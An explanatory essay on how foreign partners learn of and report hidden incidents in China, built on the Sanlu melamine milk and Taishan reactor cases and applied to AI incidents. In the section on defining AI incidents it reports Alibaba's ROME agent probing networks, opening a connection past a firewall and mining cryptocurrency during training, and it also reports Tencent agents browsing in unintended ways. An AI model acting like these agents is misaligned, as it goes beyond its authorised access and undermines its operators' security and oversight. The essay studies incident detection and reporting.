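# Foreign business partners and incidents inside China: the 2008 Sanlu milk and 2021 Taishan reactor cases, and what they suggest for AI

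## How a foreign company comes to know of an incident in China

Foreign companies own parts of Chinese businesses, sell them machinery, buy their goods, rent them computers and invest in them. If something goes wrong at one of these businesses and its managers or local officials keep it quiet, can the foreign company make it public?

At least twice, a foreign company has privately told a government about an incident at its Chinese partner before the news became public. In 2008 the New Zealand dairy company Fonterra told its government that Sanlu, a Chinese milk producer of which it owned 43 per cent, was selling contaminated infant formula. A full recall came within days of New Zealand telling Beijing. In 2021 the French reactor supplier Framatome asked the US government for permission to help with damaged fuel at the Taishan nuclear plant in southern China, and the American broadcaster CNN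 obtained the request.

Chinese companies and institutes that train AI models have foreign partners too, and have begun to have incidents. On 16 October 2026 the internet company Tencent acknowledged that AI agents it was using for tests had browsed the web in ways it did not intend, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own, for instance by opening web pages and running code.) Outside researchers had spotted the agents. Whether a foreign business partner could spot such behaviour depends first on what it can see.

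### What each kind of partner sees

A foreign partner here means any company based outside China that co-owns, supplies, hosts, finances or buys from a Chinese company. These partners vary widely in how much they can see of what happens inside the Chinese company.

A foreign company may be a minority shareholder in a joint venture, a company whose Chinese and foreign owners each have seats on the board. Its directors read the board papers and can ask for test results, but they see little of the company's operations between meetings and depend on management to decide what to tell them and when. Fonterra had three directors on Sanlu's board. According to the NZ Herald, they heard on 2 August 2008 that parents had been ringing the company's help line about sick babies since March. The French utility EDF owned 30 per cent of the Taishan plant. When it learned that gases were building up in the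 water circuit that cools the reactor core, it requested an extraordinary board meeting so that management could present "all the data", according to its *Information relating to reactor n°1 of Taishan nuclear power plant*.

An equipment supplier with a service contract but no ownership stake may know more than a part-owner, because it needs operating data to do its job. Framatome wrote in a memo of 8 June 2021 that on 30 May Taishan had reached 90 per cent of the limit at which the plant would have to shut down (*US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility*, WTOP, 2021, republished from CNN). The supplier gets this data only while the contract lasts, and only for the equipment it services.

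Buyers can send the product to a laboratory, which may find a contaminant without finding out who put it there or whether anyone at the factory knew.

A cloud host, a company that rents out computers and storage over the internet, normally sees how much processing power a customer uses, where its network traffic goes and what the security software flags. It does not normally read the customer's files, so it may know that something odd is happening without knowing what. A financial investor with a small holding and no board seat knows even less, because it gets only accounts and regulatory filings, where an incident shows up months later as a legal cost or a fall in sales, if at all.

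### Why a warning that fails locally may work in Beijing

Chinese officials depend on the level of government above them for promotion, so a city government has good reason to hide anything that would make it look bad, and its superiors have good reason to want to know. A warning given to city officials may therefore never reach Beijing. A foreign government that can call a ministry there can bypass those officials.

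There is decent evidence that local officials hide problems from their superiors. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) studied leaked emails from the propaganda department of one prefecture (the layer of government between province and county) in south central China. The emails contained 643 monitoring reports covering 3,423 online complaints from 2012 to 2014, and showed which complaints the department passed on to the province. The department was less likely to pass on complaints that accused the prefecture of embezzlement, graft or violence than complaints about schools or pollution. Officials hid problems by leaving them out of what they sent to the province, and seldom falsified anything.

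This finding comes from one prefecture, where local officials held back some kinds of bad news more than others. Pollution complaints got through more easily than corruption complaints. If accidents follow the same pattern, they would tend to be hidden when officials had some part in them, as inspectors, licensors or friends of the management.

More recent cases fit this pattern. In 2025, hundreds of children at a kindergarten in Gansu province showed raised levels of lead in their blood. Investigators found that hospital staff had altered test results, lowering one child's from about 440 micrograms per litre to 103, according to Sixth Tone's *Gansu Kindergarten Poisoning* (2025). The Communist Party's central discipline body then opened proceedings against provincial and city officials. More than a week after the 2021 floods in Zhengzhou, the city had reported 97 deaths to higher authorities.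 The count later reached 380, and Sixth Tone reported that provincial and central authorities had to push the city "several times" to be more open.

*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) offers an explanation for why the central government sometimes welcomes news of a scandal in a provincial town, despite the embarrassment. In its formal model, an authoritarian government does best, under some conditions, by letting journalists investigate its lower officials. The reporting improves governance, but the government permits less of it when social tension rises and the news might set off a general revolt.

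But all this assumes that the central government has no interest of its own in keeping the incident quiet. At Taishan, the safety regulator was a national agency and the majority owner was a state company, so there was no city government to bypass. An AI developer that Beijing regards as a national asset would probably resemble Taishan more than Sanlu.

### Private warning, disclosure and exposure

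Private warning, disclosure and exposure are different acts, though people tend to describe them all as "blowing the whistle". A private warning goes to a partner, a regulator or a government, but not to the public. In a disclosure, the responsible firm publishes the incident itself. In an exposure, the incident becomes publicly known against the wishes of those who control the information, whoever brings that about.

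A research group called Swarmchasers exposed the Tencent incident by publishing its findings on a Wednesday, and Tencent acknowledged the incident that Friday. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* described this as apparently the first known case of a major Chinese company admitting to rogue agents. Confirming what others have already published is a form of disclosure, but it doesn't show that a firm would have spoken unprompted.

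A private warning may also not lead to public disclosure. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities but not to the public. He adds that no comprehensive US federal rule guarantees public disclosure either. So a Chinese developer could have an accident and follow the rules fully without telling anyone but the authorities.

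### Access, motive, channel, response

Whether a foreign partner's knowledge ends in exposure comes down to four things.

Whether a foreign partner learns of an incident depends partly on its access to the company. Fonterra's directors were present when Sanlu's managers described the complaints, whereas a pension fund holding the same shares would have had to wait for the accounts.

Framatome, the foreign partner at Taishan, had something to gain by speaking. The plant's majority owner, the Chinese state company CGN, was on the Entity List, as Nuclear Engineering International noted. This is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Framatome therefore had to describe the fault to US officials before it could send American know-how to fix it.

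Fonterra had a channel for reporting the incident through its home government (the government of the country where a foreign partner is based), which had an embassy in Beijing.

The New Zealand and US governments responded differently. In the Sanlu case, New Zealand's ambassador and his staff called the relevant Chinese agencies on 9 September 2008, according to the NZ Herald. US officials who had Framatome's memo held several meetings and judged that Taishan was not at "crisis level", WTOP reported.

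Outsiders most easily misjudge a company's motive for speaking up. A company that does so risks losing its contracts and its licence to operate in China, and possibly being sued for breach of confidence. Its concern for the public has to outweigh these risks. Framatome's position was unusual because staying silent would also have harmed its own interests.

### What counts as an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has published a definition that works across borders. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give it in its current form. An AI incident is an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm of one of these kinds:

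- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard.

That distinction is more useful to a statistician than it is here, because near misses are the easiest incidents for a developer to keep to itself. "AI incident" therefore has to cover near misses as well as harms, including cases where a system acts outside what its operators authorised. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists companies, users, victims and "others with knowledge of incidents" as possible reporters. A foreign partner would usually belong to the last group, if it knew about the incident.

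The hard part for a foreign company is finding out that an incident has happened. Contaminated milk puts children in hospital, and any competent laboratory can test what is left in the tin. A leaking fuel rod releases gas that instruments can detect. An AI incident, by contrast, may leave no physical trace, and the only evidence may be logs on one company's servers.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from a team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, describes such an incident involving an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training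 runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. Nobody had asked the agent to probe the network or mine cryptocurrency. In the most striking instance, it had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, of a type that can let an outsider in past the firewall. It had also used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

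If the cloud and the training team had belonged to different companies, one foreign and one Chinese, the cloud host would have had the alerts and the developer would have had the training records. The incident would have looked to the host like a break-in at a customer. The host might have notified the customer and quite possibly done nothing more. Even the Alibaba team, which had access to both the alerts and the training records, began with the wrong explanation.

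The Tencent case shows how much outsiders depend on luck to learn of an incident. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts to get information out of Amap, Alibaba's map service, by agents on infrastructure it linked to Tencent Cloud. It could count them because the agents had left traces on a public web service run by a third party, according to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026). If the agents had stayed inside Tencent's own network, an outsider would have had nothing to count. Even with the traces, the researchers could not tell whether any agent had read what came back or finished its task, The Indian Express reported.

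### The cases that never came out

Researchers can study only the incidents that eventually became public. Suppose two foreign companies had spoken up about hidden incidents in China over the past twenty years. The public record would contain the same two cases whether three companies had learned of such incidents or three hundred. Sanlu and Taishan can therefore show, step by step, how a private message became public news, but not how often this happens. Cases that ended differently help to show which step failed, although those also became public eventually.

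The known cases probably also over-represent incidents that make people ill or set off instruments, because those are hard to hide for long. This makes the milk and reactor cases a weaker guide to software incidents, which may do neither.

Incident databases do not solve this problem. When Perset and colleagues described the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, it took its cases from reputable news outlets, so it left out any incident that no journalist had heard of. Colville reviewed what Chinese laboratories have admitted in their own papers and found agents exploiting network access that their test environments already allowed, and in some cases crashing internal systems. He found no admission that an agent had broken out of a properly secured environment or caused a security incident in someone else's systems. Such incidents may not have happened, or the firms may have left them out.

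Pan and Chen could measure concealment only because somebody leaked the emails, including the reports that officials had withheld. To do the same for foreign partners, a researcher would need the internal correspondence of companies that learned of an incident and said nothing.

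## Fonterra and the Sanlu milk contamination, 2008

Sanlu made infant formula in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province in northern China. In 2008 it was the country's biggest producer, and families who could not afford foreign brands bought its cheaper ones. Some of its formula contained melamine, a chemical used to make plastics. Babies who regularly drank the contaminated formula developed kidney stones, and at least six died.

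### Why there was melamine in the milk

Dairies reject milk that is low in protein. The standard test estimates protein by measuring nitrogen, which all protein contains. Melamine is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight, compared with roughly one-sixth for milk protein, so a gram of melamine registers as about four grams of protein. A supplier could water down milk, add melamine and still pass the test.

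In a baby's kidneys, melamine combines with uric acid, a normal waste product, to form crystals that grow into stones. The stones can block the flow of urine, and a blocked kidney may fail. Chemists who analysed stones from 15 cases treated in Beijing found about two molecules of uric acid for every one of melamine.

Tan and Koubaridis (2008) reported in *Govt helps Fonterra protect its directors* that government testers found 2,563 milligrams of melamine per kilogram in Sanlu's powder, compared with 0.09 to 619 milligrams per kilogram in other companies' products. A Chinese official told them that the other firms' powder contained enough melamine to deceive, while Sanlu's contained enough to kill.

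The official toll kept rising for months. In late September 2008 it stood at about 53,000 sick children and four deaths. On 1 December the Ministry of Health raised its count of sick children to more than 290,000, of whom 51,900 had been hospitalized. The ministry had received reports of 11 suspected deaths and had confirmed three. By January 2009 the official figures were about 300,000 children affected, 54,000 hospitalized and six deaths. The real number of deaths may well be higher.

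Zhao and Lim (2008), in *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal*, put much of the blame on the way Sanlu bought its milk. Foreign companies dominated the expensive end of the formula market, so Chinese dairies competed for the cheap end while the government held prices down. Sanlu's main rivals also bought milk in Hebei. Sanlu relied on independent collection stations, which neither the company nor the state supervised. Police arrested two brothers who had supplied one of these stations. The brothers could not sell their milk because it had too little protein, until they learned of melamine. Government inspectors were unlikely to catch the fraud, because the national quality regulator let Sanlu, as a recognised national brand, skip inspections.

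### What Fonterra owned and what it knew

Fonterra agreed in December 2005 to pay US$107 million for 43 per cent of Sanlu, three of the seven board seats and a place on the executive team, according to SourceWatch's *Fonterra and the Chinese contaminated milk scandal*. Fonterra's chief executive, Andrew Ferrier, later explained the purchase by saying that Sanlu had operated successfully for 50 years. He said in the Otago Daily Times' *Melamine policy was clear* that Fonterra had meant to introduce New Zealand-style controls over the whole supply chain step by step, but the adulteration happened before it had finished doing so.

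Fonterra's directors had three of the seven votes on Sanlu's board, so they could argue with its managers but not overrule them. Sanlu had received complaints as early as December 2007. Its chairwoman, Tian Wenhua, told a court that she learned of them in mid-May 2008 and set up a team to deal with them. By Fonterra's account, its directors heard nothing until the board meeting of 2 August. Sanlu told them there that neither its own tests nor those of three outside centres had found melamine until the day before.

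When an official investigation later showed that Sanlu had been looking into complaints for eight months before that meeting, Fonterra's chairman, Henry van der Heyden, called the failure to inform his company "frankly appalling". The failure suggests that a large shareholding and three directors gave Fonterra less access to information than they appeared to.

### Thirty-eight days from the boardroom to Beijing

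New Zealand's foreign ministry published a timeline of its role in the affair, which Ferrier accepted as accurate. The timeline appeared in TNT Magazine's *NZ embassy waited for more info on contaminated milk*. The dates on which Chinese officials informed one another come from Hebei's vice-governor, Yang Chongyong, quoted in the Taipei Times (2008).

| Date in 2008 | Days since board meeting | Event |
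|---|---|---|
| 2 August | 0 | Sanlu's board learns that the formula contains melamine; Sanlu informs the Shijiazhuang city government |
| 8 August | 6 | The Beijing Olympics open |
| 14 August | 12 | Fonterra drops an informal hint to a New Zealand embassy official |
| 19 August | 17 | Fonterra asks the embassy how Beijing would respond to notification of a local health issue |
| 22 August | 20 | Fonterra tells the embassy that Sanlu has contaminated product and that it wants a full recall |
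| 24 August | 22 | The Olympics end |
| 31 August | 29 | The embassy sends a report to Wellington |
| 5 September | 34 | The foreign ministry finishes a formal report for ministers |
| 8 September | 37 | New Zealand ministers meet; a newspaper in Gansu province reports babies with kidney stones |
| 9 September | 38 | The embassy calls agencies in Beijing; the city informs Hebei province |
| 10 September | 39 | Hebei informs the central government |
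| 11 September | 40 | A Shanghai newspaper names Sanlu; the public recall begins |

News of the contamination took 38 days to get from Sanlu's board to Beijing by way of New Zealand. Fonterra told the New Zealand embassy nothing for the first 12 days. After the embassy got its first hint, it took 17 days to send Wellington a report, and Wellington took another nine to contact Beijing, so the New Zealand government accounted for 26 of the 38 days.

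Fonterra gave that first hint in a remark to an official at a social function, according to NBR's *Sanlu, DCD, Botulism scare* (2013). The official heard that a small number of children were sick and that Sanlu appeared to have been *receiving* milk containing melamine. The columnist Fran O'Sullivan (2008), in *Embassy officials slow to call toxic alert*, pointed out that Fonterra knew more than this. Its directors had heard on 2 August that the infant formula itself was contaminated.

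Probably the most frustrating exchange in the chronology took place on 19 August, when Fonterra asked the embassy how the Chinese government would respond to being told of a local health issue. The embassy answered that local authorities would normally inform the central government. This described the procedure correctly, but the city had by then known for 17 days, and Fonterra had been pressing it for a recall all that time without getting one. Three days later Fonterra gave the embassy a fuller account. In the week that followed, the ambassador, Tony Browne, telephoned Wellington to say that Fonterra had a "sensitive problem" and that he would report formally once he trusted the information he was getting. The ministry later defended the delay by saying that the embassy had at first had too little information for an authoritative report.

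The trade minister, Phil Goff, discussed the embassy's report with officials on 2 September and asked for more information. On 5 September the ministry faxed a briefing paper to the home of the prime minister, Helen Clark. The NZ Herald later obtained a partly deleted copy under New Zealand's Official Information Act, and Oliver (2008) described it in *Gangsters linked to milk scandal*. Officials wrote that the harm to infants was the most serious concern. They also wanted ministers to act in a way that "minimises the risks to New Zealand's reputation and interests", and they supplied lines to use if reporters asked.

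The paper also reported Fonterra's assurance to officials that by mid-September all the adulterated product "should have been accounted for or consumed". Officials took this to mean that Sanlu and Fonterra had achieved a nearly full recall by other methods. But any powder that had been consumed had been drunk by babies, which a recall is meant to prevent. Clark seems to have read the paper differently from the people who wrote it. She called ministers together on 8 September, and they instructed the embassy to go directly to the central government in Beijing.

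The sources disagree about when Fonterra notified the New Zealand government. Clark said she first heard on 5 September, and Zhao and Lim give that as the day Fonterra brought the matter to New Zealand. NBR gives 8 September. According to the ministry's timeline, however, those were the days officials passed the matter up to ministers, and Fonterra sent no new message on either. An embassy is part of its government, so the fairest date is 22 August, when Fonterra told the embassy plainly that product was contaminated and that it wanted a full recall.

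Sources also disagree, by a day, about when New Zealand told Beijing. East Asia Forum gives 8 September, the day of the order, but the calls came on the 9th.

### Sanlu, the city and the censors

In a letter on 2 August, Sanlu told the city government about the contamination and asked officials to "increase control and coordination of the media" so that the recall could go ahead in a good environment. The city kept the news from the provincial government for more than five weeks. Wang Jianguo, a city spokesman, disclosed the letter to the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, and Gulf News' *China firm at centre of milk scandal requests cover-up help* quotes it from there.

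Sanlu began a trade recall in early August, in which a company takes stock back from wholesalers and shops without telling the public. (Ferrier gave the starting date as 2 August on one occasion and 6 August on another.) The recall did not warn parents who already had a tin at home, and it did not clear the shelves. According to O'Sullivan (2008), in *Clark should order inquiry into poisoned-milk crisis*, Sanlu told some shops that the product was wrongly packaged, and Wal-Mart and Carrefour kept stocking milk powder until the public recall in September.

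On 11 August a public relations agency drew up a crisis plan for Sanlu. It recommended giving the victims' families whatever they asked for to keep them quiet for at least two years, and buying advertising from Baidu, China's main search engine, if Baidu filtered out bad news in return. The plan leaked onto a Chinese blog a month later. Baidu said it had refused. Fonterra did not dispute that the document was genuine, but its spokesman said Sanlu's board had never seen it.

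Sanlu was asking for silence when the authorities were already imposing it. Human Rights Watch reported that a list of topics the Chinese media could not cover during the Olympics included "all food safety issues". The evidence for the list is imperfect, because it became public through an anonymous blogger, as the Financial Times' *Officials knew of tainted baby milk* (2008) noted, and the central government denied issuing it. But the list is consistent with what an editor at the investigative newspaper Southern Weekend wrote on his blog. He said that one of his reporters had prepared a story in late July about babies who fell ill after drinking Sanlu formula, and that the paper could not run it because of the Games. Sanlu still received favourable publicity. One of its publicists carried the Olympic torch through Shijiazhuang on 30 July, as the China Media Project recorded, and on 2 September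 state television presented the company as a model of product safety.

The city government hid the problem, and six of its officials lost their jobs. But if the Olympic directive was real, central officials had banned the reporting that could have told them about Sanlu, which makes it less clear that they would have wanted to know. *City government admits its fault in milk debacle* (Lee) reports that Wang, the city spokesman, admitted that Shijiazhuang's officials had lacked "political sensitivity" and had carried out orders from above, which he did not specify, without thinking through the consequences.

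Sanlu also went on making contaminated formula. According to the indictment of its managers, it produced 72 batches, or 904 tonnes, between 2 August and 12 September, and sold 69 of them for 48 million yuan. O'Sullivan (2009), in *Sanlu scandal still tripping up Fonterra*, contrasted these figures with van der Heyden and Ferrier's assurances to the press that contaminated production had stopped in early August. Fonterra's directors either did not know that it had continued in the weeks after they learned of the poison, or knew and did not say so. Ferrier said that they did not know. If that is true, Fonterra's reassurance to its own government relied on information from the same managers who had kept the problem from the board since the previous year.

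### The European document

At her trial on 31 December 2008, Tian said she had kept the factory running because she trusted a document shown to her by a director whom Fonterra had appointed. According to the document, the European Union allowed up to 20 milligrams of melamine per kilogram of milk. She dated Fonterra's notification to 13 August, and Sanlu then sold products with up to 10 milligrams per kilogram.

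In *Convicted Sanlu boss blames Fonterra*, Ferrier confirmed to Hembry (2009) that a Fonterra representative had given Tian such a document soon after 2 August, but he denied that it amounted to permission. He said Fonterra's staff knew little about the chemical, so they had searched worldwide for information and passed on what they found, some of it in draft. He told the NZ Herald that this document was a provisional European statement. He also said Fonterra had told Sanlu throughout that the only acceptable level was zero.

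Tian's lawyer, Liang Zikan, named the director as Patrick Kwok. Fonterra would not confirm the name and said the sender's identity was irrelevant because the document had come from Fonterra China. Fonterra's other two directors on the board were Bob Major and Mark Wilson.

It is hard to find a European rule that matches Tian's figure. Hembry found a 2002 directive on plastics that touch food. Its limit for melamine leaching out of the plastic was 30 milligrams per kilogram, assuming an adult weighing at least 60 kilograms. He also found an October 2008 decision, made after the scandal broke, that ordered the destruction of Chinese products containing milk if they had more than 2.5 milligrams of melamine per kilogram. Food Standards Australia New Zealand lists the same limit for dairy-based foods in the EU, Canada and China. China set a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram for infant formula,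 a tenth of what Sanlu had allowed.

Both sides agree that Fonterra handed over the document, but they disagree about what Fonterra said when it did so. Ferrier said that staff had kept minutes of the phone calls in which they insisted on zero melamine. Those minutes would settle the disagreement, but Fonterra declined to release them while Tian was appealing. Liang called the minutes irrelevant, arguing that Sanlu's suppliers, not Sanlu, had added the melamine.

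Even if Tian's account is entirely right, it explains only part of what she did. A belief that 20 milligrams was safe might explain why she sold powder with 10, but not why she left parents to use up older tins when samples of Sanlu's powder contained more than 2,500. On the most charitable reading, Fonterra's mistake was to give a number to a partner who was looking for a reason to keep selling.

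### Should Fonterra have gone public in August?

In its defence, Fonterra said it had pushed for a public recall "from day one" but the city had blocked it. A spokeswoman said the company had approached the Shijiazhuang government because that was "established local procedure" (South China Morning Post, *Officials 'knew of tainted milk for a month'*). Reporters repeatedly asked Ferrier why Fonterra had not announced the contamination itself. He answered that it would have been irresponsible for Sanlu to ignore the Chinese authorities' guidelines, and that Fonterra, "as a minority shareholder", could only keep pushing (NZ Herald, *Fonterra says somebody sabotaged milk*, 2008).

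The evidence supports the main claim in this defence. The city government later admitted failing to act, and Lee reported that it had ignored Fonterra's calls for a public recall.

On 15 September Clark said that Fonterra had "behaved responsibly at all times" but had been dealing with local politicians inclined to cover things up, according to the Otago Daily Times' *NZ officials 'blew whistle' on milk scare*. But a week later she told a radio station that the company had been "too reactive from the beginning" and had taken too long to speak, the NZ Herald's *Fonterra slow to speak on milk scandal* (2008) reported. By then people were also asking why her own embassy had waited 17 days, and she accepted that, with hindsight, the question was reasonable.

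The Green Party thought Fonterra should have spoken out much earlier, and O'Sullivan argued this at length. Fonterra's executives had debated whether it was right to stay silent. O'Sullivan thought Ferrier should have announced the contamination himself once leaving the matter to Sanlu had clearly failed. This would have embarrassed local officials, she argued, but fewer babies would have fallen ill and perhaps fewer would have died. She thought both Fonterra and the New Zealand government had got into the habit of not offending China, with which New Zealand had recently concluded a free trade deal. In 2004 the government had held back news that Beijing was refusing new permits for New Zealand meat, to avoid spoiling a trade ceremony.

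Fonterra had reason to fear going public. When Beijing began its crackdown in September, the New Zealand government worked to prevent the arrest of the company's three directors, although they belonged to the side that had wanted a recall. A public announcement in August, during the Olympics and against the city's wishes, could have put them in more danger. Henry Chung, a lecturer at Massey University in New Zealand, told the NZ Herald that a public recall without Chinese cooperation would have been a serious business mistake.

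An announcement would probably have helped the children, whatever its effect on Fonterra's business. Most of the 300,000 had presumably been drinking the formula since before August, and nothing Fonterra said could have undone that, but parents who still had tins could have stopped using them 40 days sooner. Chinese newspapers might not have carried the news, but August 2008 was an unusually good time to tell the foreign press, because temporary Olympic rules allowed foreign reporters to interview anyone in China who agreed to talk. Instead, on 8 August, Bob Major gave the NZ Herald an upbeat interview about the company's Chinese operations. Fonterra said his trip to Auckland had been scheduled long before.

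Before holding a press conference, Fonterra could also have gone beyond lobbying the city and told a central ministry in private. Ferrier said that Fonterra had wanted "to work within the Chinese system", but that system included the Ministry of Health and the national quality regulator. Neither Fonterra's account nor the New Zealand timeline mentions the company approaching either of them before 9 September. A private warning would have avoided most of the risks of a public one. This seems a stronger criticism of Fonterra than its failure to go to the newspapers, since its own government gave such a warning a few weeks later and nobody was arrested for it.

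### Would it have come out anyway?

Clark said, "We were the whistleblowers", and much of the foreign press accepted this. In another account, New Zealand played a smaller part.

Doctors in Gansu, a poor province in the northwest, had noticed the illness well before Sanlu's board discussed it. On 16 July the province told the Ministry of Health about children with kidney stones who had all drunk the same brand of powder. The ministry said it did not establish the cause until 1 September, according to East Asia Forum. Elsewhere, a urologist at a children's hospital reported similar cases to the national quality regulator on 24 July and got no definite reply. On 8 September a Gansu newspaper reported 14 babies with kidney stones and linked them to a formula it did not name. National media picked up the story, also without naming the brand, while people on a Chinese internet forum said it was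 Sanlu. On 11 September Jian Guangzhou, a reporter at the Oriental Morning Post in Shanghai, named the company, and the Ministry of Health confirmed his story that evening.

New Zealand's ministers met on 8 September, the day the Gansu newspaper published its story. The next day, the embassy made its calls and the city of Shijiazhuang finally reported to the province. Zhao and Lim write that it was "no coincidence" that the city's report came right after the Gansu story. Clark thought the report was her doing, and that a "very heavy hand" had come down on the local authorities once New Zealand spoke to Beijing. Both explanations fit the dates. Choosing between them would require knowing what time the embassy called and whether anyone in Beijing then phoned Hebei.

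A report in the Otago Daily Times might favour Clark. It said Chinese officials complained that they were not alerted until 9 September. If these were central officials, New Zealand must have alerted them, because the province did not report to Beijing until the 10th. But they may have been Hebei officials, who heard from the city on the 9th.

The scandal would very likely have become public without New Zealand's intervention, probably within weeks. The Olympics were over, babies were falling sick in several provinces, and reporters from at least two newspapers were on the story. The Ministry of Health also said it had known the cause since 1 September, which makes it less likely that Beijing acted only because a foreign ambassador told it something new.

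New Zealand may still have affected how fast Beijing acted and how far it went. The Gansu doctors knew that babies were ill and what they had been drinking. New Zealand could add that Sanlu's own tests had found melamine on 1 August and that the city government had known since 2 August. Sanlu's spokespeople were still blaming counterfeiters on 11 September, and anyone in Beijing who had heard from the embassy would have known this was false. Handling the matter quietly also became riskier once a foreign government knew, because Beijing could not control what Wellington would say. These are inferences from what each side knew, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed them.

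New Zealand warned Beijing privately, and Clark spoke about the warning only after the recall had begun. Chinese parents learned from a Shanghai newspaper which formula to stop using. Fonterra, like Framatome in 2021, told a government and left it to others to inform the public.

The openness did not last long. Zhao and Lim, writing at the end of September, praised Beijing for its "high level of transparency" with the public and with other countries. But a Chinese blogger translated in Global Voices' *China* (2008) wrote that on 15 September the propaganda department ordered the media to stop investigating, and that Xinhua, the state news agency, switched from criticizing the officials handling the crisis to praising them. Human Rights Watch likewise found that censors allowed only vetted articles from Xinhua. On 8 October the government announced that it would stop updating the number of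 victims because kidney stones were not infectious. These accounts can both be true, since Beijing recalled the product, tested 109 companies and published the results, including those for 21 other dairies with melamine in their powder, but also kept reporters from investigating further.

### What it cost

A creditor petitioned for Sanlu's bankruptcy, which the authorities declared on 24 December 2008, less than four months after state television had praised the company. In January 2009 a court in Shijiazhuang sentenced Tian to life in prison and fined her 24.7 million yuan. Three other executives received prison sentences of 15, eight and five years. The court also sentenced two men to death, one for producing a melamine powder that he sold as protein and the other for selling adulterated milk to Sanlu and other dairies. The state executed both men that November.

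The city's Communist Party secretary, its mayor, a vice-mayor and the heads of three bureaus lost their posts, according to Lee. Li Changjiang, the head of the national quality regulator, also lost his. Officials put lawsuits against Sanlu on hold in October, and in January police detained five parents who had held a news conference about their sick children.

Fonterra wrote off its whole stake, at a cost of NZ$201 million. The Chinese authorities did not charge its directors, and van der Heyden said Chinese officials had told him the company had acted correctly. He also cited an independent review that cleared Fonterra's board, but would not publish it or say who had conducted it. The company gave US$5 million over five years to a Chinese charity for mothers and infants, and insisted this was not compensation.

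Some parents tried to sue Fonterra in Hong Kong. The Small Claims Tribunal there dismissed their claims in May 2010, partly because Fonterra was a minority shareholder that did not control production, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sanlu lawsuits re tainted milk in China*. The same limited control had left Fonterra unable to order a recall.

Fonterra had another contamination scare in 2013, over whey protein from one of its own factories in New Zealand. After months of testing, results on 31 July pointed to bacteria that can cause botulism. Fonterra told the New Zealand authorities and eight customers on 2 August and issued a public statement the next day, according to NBR. The prime minister, John Key, complained that this was too slow.

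## Framatome and the Taishan reactor, 2021

The Taishan nuclear plant is in Guangdong province, 140 kilometres west of Hong Kong. Its two reactors were the first to enter service using the EPR, a large French water-cooled design. By October 2020 there were signs that some fuel rods in unit 1 were leaking. The reactor kept running, and the public heard nothing until June 2021, when CNN reported that Framatome, the reactor's designer, had warned the US government of an "imminent radiological threat".

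Framatome wanted to help a customer, and US law required it to get a permit first, which meant explaining the problem to American officials. The company was not trying to alert the public, and there is no evidence that the fault harmed anyone. Fonterra, by contrast, had gone to its own government rather than a foreign one, in the hope of getting a recall.

### What gas in the cooling water means

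A fuel rod is a long, sealed metal tube full of ceramic uranium pellets. The metal, called cladding, separates the pellets from the water that flows past and carries away their heat. The water runs through a closed loop, the primary circuit, inside a thick-walled building called the containment. Taishan 1's core holds 241 bundles of rods, called assemblies, of 265 rods each, according to World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*.

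When uranium atoms split, they produce krypton, xenon and other elements. If the cladding cracks or wears through, these two gases get into the water, along with some iodine and caesium. Krypton and xenon are noble gases, which hardly react with anything, so they travel with the water instead of sticking to the metal. Operators monitor the water continuously, and a rise in these gases is an early sign of a damaged rod. They can use the amount of gas to estimate how many rods are leaking, but the estimate is rough until they open the reactor and look.

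Fuel rods fail fairly often. World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1* cites International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures of about 14 leaks per million rods loaded. At that rate, a core of Taishan's size would have about one. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, estimates that Chinese reactors shut down six to eight times a year because of failed fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Operator to decide on Taishan 1 outage, says EDF*.

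The word "leak" caused much of the confusion that followed, because gas can leak from a fuel rod into the water or from the plant into the air. On 3 June Framatome told the US Department of Energy that the reactor was leaking fission gas, WTOP reported. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, told CNN that a gas leak would indicate that "some of their containment is broken". Nothing that EDF or the Chinese authorities later published suggests that the containment was broken. The damaged barrier was the fuel rods' cladding, and the primary circuit and the containment still separated the gas from the outside air.

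The two kinds of leak are connected, though, because nuclear plants release a little radioactive gas in normal operation, within limits the regulator sets. More gas in the water can therefore mean a slightly higher radiation dose outside the plant, even if nothing else breaks.

### Who owned the plant and who knew

The Chinese state company CGN owned 51 per cent of the joint venture that runs Taishan, EDF 30 per cent and Guangdong Energy Group, a provincial utility, 19 per cent. (EDF's own statements give CGN 70 per cent, presumably by counting the two Chinese owners together.) Framatome designed the reactors, supplied fuel for them and did maintenance there, but owned no share of the joint venture. Framatome was a subsidiary of EDF, which held 75.5 per cent of its shares. CNN called Framatome a part-owner of the plant, and Caixin's *China Says There’s No Radiation Leak at Taishan Nuclear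 Plant* (2021) repeated the mistake.

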